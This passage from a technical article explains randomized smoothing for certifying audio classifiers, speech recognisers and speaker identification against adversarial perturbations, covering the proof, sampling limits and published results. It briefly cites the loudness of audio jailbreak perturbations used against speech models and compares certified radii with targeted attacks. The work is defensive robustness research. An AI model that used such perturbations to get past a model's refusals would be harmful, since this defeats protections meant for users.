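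### The theorem

The basic guarantee is for a classifier, such as a keyword spotter. Let f be the classifier. The smoothed classifier g outputs whichever label f gives most often across all possible noisy copies of the recording:

g(x) = the label k that maximises P(f(x + η) = k), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Suppose the most common label has probability p, and p is more than a half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then gives the same label to x + δ for every δ shorter than

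R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the same label, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal number falls below with probability p. R is about σ if 84% of the copies get the same label, and about 2.33σ if 99% do.

The proof starts with the set of all recordings to which f gives that label. Noisy copies of x form a cloud, and a share p of the cloud lies inside the set. The attacker shifts the whole cloud by δ. The set could have any shape, so to find how much of the shifted cloud must still be inside, the proof uses the worst shape, which holds a share p of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one.

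A standard result about statistical tests, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, identifies this worst set. It consists of the points that are most typical of the original cloud compared with the shifted one. Both clouds are Gaussian and equally wide, so these points all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards it. The share still inside is

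Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above a half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, which happens when ‖δ‖ = R.

The argument holds however the attacker found δ, even if they know the model, the noise level and the proof itself, and average as many gradients as they like. This is because the model can't treat the two clouds very differently if they overlap so much that even the perfect judge often confuses them.

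The table shows what this guarantees for the example clip when σ = 0.01 and 99% of noisy copies get the right label.

| Length of the perturbation | SNR | Noisy copies still labelled correctly, at least |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 63 dB | 91% |
| 2σ | 57 dB | 63% |
| 2.33σ | 56 dB | 50% |
| 3σ | 53 dB | 25% |
| 25σ | 35 dB | 0% |

The last column also applies to the noise defence, which uses a single noisy copy. Against a perturbation of length σ, each run gives the right answer with a probability of at least 91%. The remaining chance of failure, up to 9% per run, matters if the attacker can keep trying.

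The proof requires the noise to have the same distribution around x + δ as around x. Noise shaped to each recording doesn't meet this condition. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, PALS trains with noise that changes shape from frame to frame, so the certificate applies to a separate version with a fixed noise shape.

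### Estimating p by sampling

Nobody can run a model on every possible noisy copy, so the defender has to estimate p. Park and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each recording to choose the label and 10,000 fresh ones to count how often the model gave that label. From the count they calculated a lower bound on p, using a method that sets the bound too high at most once in 1,000 times, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

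The sampling also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, the defender still can't conclude that p is 1. A label with a probability of 0.9993 would produce 10,000 matching answers about once in 1,000 times, so the lower bound is

0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9993

and the radius is 3.2σ. No recording can do better with this many copies, even if the model never makes a mistake. If 9,900 of the copies agree, the radius drops to about 2.2σ.

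| Noisy copies, all giving the same label | Largest radius | SNR for the example clip, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4σ | 71 dB |
| 100 | 1.5σ | 60 dB |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 55 dB |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 53 dB |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 51 dB |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ | 50 dB |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 10,000 to a million extends the certified radius by less than 3 dB. At σ = 0.01, a 35 dB perturbation has a length of 25σ, and certifying against it would take more than 10¹³⁸ copies, all with the same label. In practice, the only way to get a much larger radius is to add louder noise.

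### Why longer recordings get weaker guarantees

With 10,000 copies, the quietest noise that will do the job follows from the formulas above. For a recording with d samples, the loudest perturbation the defender can certify against has an SNR of

SNR of the noise + 10 · log₁₀(d) − 10 dB

The last two terms add up to 39 dB for the example clip, which has 80,000 samples. Noise at 14 dB (σ = 0.01) therefore gives a guarantee down to 53 dB.

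The gap is so large because the certificate depends on the noise's size along a single direction, which is only σ, while the noise in all directions interferes with the speech.

Doubling the length of a recording without changing the loudness of the speech or the noise multiplies the Euclidean norm of each by √2. The certified radius stays at 3.2σ, so it shrinks by 3 dB relative to the speech.

| Length of recording | Guarantee with noise at 14 dB | Noise needed to cover a 35 dB attack |
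|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 46 dB | 3 dB |
| 5 seconds | 53 dB | −4 dB |
| 10 seconds | 56 dB | −7 dB |
| 30 seconds | 61 dB | −12 dB |

For the example clip, −4 dB means σ ≈ 0.08, so the noise has more than one and a half times the amplitude of the speech. Żelasko and colleagues' recognisers got at least 70% of words wrong at σ = 0.1. Proving protection is more promising for a one-second keyword, because the noise could be slightly quieter than the speech and the model only has to choose from a few words.

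The recording's length matters even more when the attacker has a limit on each sample rather than on the perturbation as a whole. An attacker who can change every sample by up to ε can make a perturbation with an L2 norm of ε√d, where d is the number of samples. At σ = 0.01, the guarantee for the example clip covers an ε of only 0.00011, while many attacks on recognisers use limits of 0.001 to 0.01. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, say that a guarantee of this kind that doesn't depend on the audio's length seems out of reach.

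### Certificates for keywords and everyday sounds

Park and colleagues certified two small classifiers, one for spoken keywords in one-second clips and one for environmental sounds in five-second clips. The accuracy column gives the share of clips that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a radius above zero.

| Clips | σ | Accuracy | Median radius | Equivalent SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
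| Keywords | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 0.008 | 84 dB |
| Keywords | 0.02 | 92.1% | 0.064 | 66 dB |
| Environmental sounds | 0.0025 | 68.7% | 0.008 | 91 dB |
| Environmental sounds | 0.02 | 65.5% | 0.064 | 73 dB |

Every median radius is 3.2σ, the largest that can be proved with 10,000 noisy copies of a clip. So for at least half the clips, every noisy copy got the same label. The number of copies mostly determines these radii, and the classifiers could probably have handled louder noise.

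Park and colleagues point out that the same radius corresponds to different SNRs in the two collections. The gap is 7 dB, which one would expect from clips that are five times as long. They attribute it to differences in the recordings' energy, but they had already brought all the recordings to the same average loudness.

Their figures also imply that they scaled the audio to a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, 20 times that of the example clip. Their σ of 0.02 is therefore equivalent to 0.001 in the example clip, an SNR of 34 dB. Noise at that level has little effect even on the older recognisers, which explains why keyword accuracy hardly changed. So the experiment doesn't show whether a keyword spotter could tolerate the 3 dB noise needed to certify against a 35 dB attack.

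A certificate covers changes only to the input that receives the noise, so results for different kinds of input are hard to compare. If the defender adds noise to the log-mel spectrogram, which holds the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, the certificate covers changes to those values and not to the waveform. For environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, certified accuracy was 68.4% with noise added to the spectrogram and 65.5% with noise added to the waveform, but the higher figure doesn't indicate a better defence because the two guarantees are different.

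There is also no simple way to convert one radius into the other. If a perturbation doubles the amplitude in a nearly silent frequency band, the natural logarithm of the energy rises by 1.39, more than 20 times a radius of 0.064. In a band where the speech has 100 times the amplitude of the perturbation, the logarithm changes by at most about 0.02. An inaudible change to the waveform can therefore fall far outside a spectrogram certificate, while a plainly audible one may fall inside it.

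Many audio programs clip the waveform, which means they set any sample above 1 to 1 and any sample below −1 to −1. If the program clips after the defender adds the noise, the theorem still holds for changes to the waveform, but its guarantee covers the classifier and the clipping step together. The guarantee therefore applies to a service that always clips, but not to the same classifier without clipping.

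Clipping reduced certified accuracy from 92.3% to 80.1% on keywords and from 68.7% to 53.7% on environmental sounds. These drops probably overstate the problem for ordinary recordings, because the test recordings had a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, which put much of the sound itself outside the permitted range. Clipping changed the keyword recordings about 270 times as much as the noise did, and the change was about two thirds as large as the recordings. In the example clip, which is 20 times quieter, noise at σ = 0.01 would push very few samples past the limit.

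### From labels to transcripts

A speech recogniser does not choose from a short list of labels, and two noisy copies of a sentence rarely give the same transcript. Olivier and Raj avoid this problem by asking only whether the transcript's word error rate is below some limit k. The two possible answers, yes and no, serve as the labels, and the theorem applies as before.

Suppose 99% of the noisy transcripts of the example clip have an error rate below 20%. At σ = 0.01, more than half of them are then guaranteed to stay below 20% under any perturbation more than 56 dB quieter than the clip. A stricter limit on the error rate makes the guarantee more useful but harder to get. If only 80% of the transcripts have an error rate below 10%, the guarantee for the 10% limit covers only perturbations more than 65 dB quieter than the clip.

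This calculation needs the correct transcript, so it works for test recordings but not for a live user. A live system could measure how far each noisy transcript is from a fixed guess. That would certify that the transcripts stay close to the guess, but the guess could be wrong.

The guarantee also applies to individual noisy transcripts, whereas Olivier and Raj's defence combines them word by word. The combined sentence could contain more errors than most of the transcripts. The system could instead choose the transcript whose median distance from the others is smallest. If more than half of the transcripts have fewer than k errors, the chosen one has fewer than 3k, because it must be within 2k of at least one transcript in that majority. This guarantee is weaker, but it applies to a sentence the system can output.

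Olivier and Raj did not certify any recordings, because a useful radius requires running the recogniser tens of thousands of times per recording. Certifying the example clip with 10,000 noisy copies means transcribing almost 14 hours of audio. Their usual 16 copies would give a radius of at most 0.4σ, which covers only perturbations quieter than 71 dB.

Newer recognisers make the idea somewhat more practical. Whisper large-v3 gets about 15% of words wrong in white noise as loud as the speech, so it might keep the error rate of most transcripts below a generous limit even at the −4 dB needed for a 35 dB certificate. But the user would have to accept that much noise on every recording, and the certificate might guarantee only that fewer than half the words are wrong.

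The same approach could work for jailbreaks by certifying whether the model refuses. Peri and colleagues' static jailbreaks had average SNRs of 62 to 68 dB. For a five-second recording, noise at 24 dB could support a guarantee down to 63 dB, which would cover many perturbations as quiet as these. Their adaptive attack used perturbations at 10 dB, which are far too loud for any certificate at that noise level to cover.

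A more detailed kind of certificate checks each word. *What Was That Again?* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses statistical tests to check whether each word belongs in the transcript and whether it can rule out words an attacker might have inserted. The system then chooses the best complete transcript through a "tournament". The tests accumulate evidence, which suggests that they could stop early on easy words instead of always using a fixed number of copies.

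Cullen, Marchant and colleagues report that this lowered the word error rate by up to 55% across four types of recogniser. It also made the system's confidence a better guide to the number of mistakes in a transcript. These results are useful for ordinary speech, but they do not prove robustness. The abstract calls the method "certification-inspired" and gives word- and sentence-level certificates without stating how large a perturbation they cover. Without that size, confidence that a word belongs in the transcript does not guarantee protection against attacks.

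The theorem could provide a guarantee for individual words. If "doctor" appears in 99% of noisy transcripts, it will still appear in more than half of them after any perturbation shorter than 2.33σ. If an attacker's word appears in only 1%, the same perturbations can't bring it up to half. Guarantees for individual words don't automatically guarantee the whole sentence, because each word could appear in 60% of the transcripts without any single transcript containing them all.

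### Certificates for speaker identification

Korzh and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to speaker identification, in which a model decides which of many enrolled people is talking. The model turns each recording into a unit vector. The system averages the vectors of five recordings for each enrolled speaker, and matches a new recording to the speaker whose average is nearest.

Instead of taking a vote, the smoothed model averages the vectors of many noisy copies. Let g(x) be this average, c₁ the nearest speaker's vector and c₂ the second nearest's. The certificate replaces p with a score that measures how clearly g(x) favours the nearest speaker:

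φ = ½ + g(x) · (c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(φ)

The researchers tested two models on three-second recordings, with σ = 0.01, 1,118 enrolled speakers and up to 100,000 noisy copies. Without noise, the models named the right speaker 88.3% and 95.0% of the time. At this noise level, the graphs of certified accuracy extend only to radii of about 0.003 to 0.006, or roughly 0.3σ to 0.6σ. For a three-second recording as loud as the example clip, a radius of 0.006 covers perturbations quieter than 65 dB. Computing a certificate took about 30 seconds with one model and two minutes with the other.

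The formula largely explains why the radii are so small. If a recording's averaged vector matches c₁ perfectly and the two speakers' vectors are at right angles, φ is 0.85 and the radius is 1.05σ. If the angle between the speakers is 60 degrees, the radius is 0.67σ. With more than a thousand people enrolled, the nearest rival is likely to sound fairly similar, and the match is never perfect. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary voting gives larger radii, but their method doesn't need class probabilities, so it suits systems that recognise people by comparing vectors.

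More noise gave larger radii but lower accuracy. Longer recordings helped up to a point, presumably because they contain more evidence about the speaker. This gain partly offsets the 3 dB lost with each doubling of length, but only while the speaker's identity is still uncertain.

The method can't certify speaker verification, the usual kind of voice login, because the formula needs a second enrolled speaker for comparison. Each certificate also covers only one recording, so another recording of the same person may have a smaller radius or none. Deepfakes aren't covered either, because a deepfake is a new recording rather than a slightly altered old one.

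### Between the proof and the best attack

In tests, smoothed models usually withstand much louder perturbations than the proof covers. For Olivier and Raj's noise-trained DeepSpeech 2 at σ = 0.01, a targeted attack needed a perturbation at 14 dB SNR, while a certificate for a clip like the example one could cover perturbations no louder than 53 dB SNR. The quietest perturbation that produces the attacker's phrase could be anywhere between these two levels, which differ by a factor of nearly 90 in amplitude. The range is narrower for attacks that only spoil the transcript, since perturbations at 35 dB raised the error rate from 11% to 30%.

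Some of the difference is probably real robustness that the theorem doesn't account for. The proof has to hold even for a model whose mistakes all lie behind one flat boundary, directly in the attacker's path. A real recogniser's mistakes in noise are more likely to be scattered in many directions, so moving the recording in one direction brings it closer to only some of them. But a model with the flat boundary does fail just beyond R, so proving a larger guarantee at the same noise level would require using something about the model besides p.

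The rest of the difference may be due to weak attacks. Korzh and colleagues found that their smoothed model stayed accurate under PGD perturbations well beyond the certified radii. The same model without smoothing did too, so the noise can't explain all of that margin. They warn that stronger attacks exist, and that accuracy under the worst of them might be closer to the certified figure.

The true level of protection lies between the certificate, which better proofs can only raise, and the test result, which better attacks can only lower. Judging by the history of random defences for images, a wide margin deserves little weight if only one or two attacks have tested it. For speech, running a longer attack with more noise draws would be an easy way to find out how much of the 39 dB gap between the certificate and the targeted attack is real protection.

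Even a correct certificate can mislead people about how safe a system is. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that users may expect too much from "guaranteed" robustness, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. A certificate is easy to misread as evidence that nobody has tampered with a recording. The defender computes it for the recording that arrives, which may already contain an attack. If an attacker's perturbation is loud enough to produce the wrong label on nearly every noisy copy, the smoothed classifier will certify that label with a radius as large as a clean recording would get.
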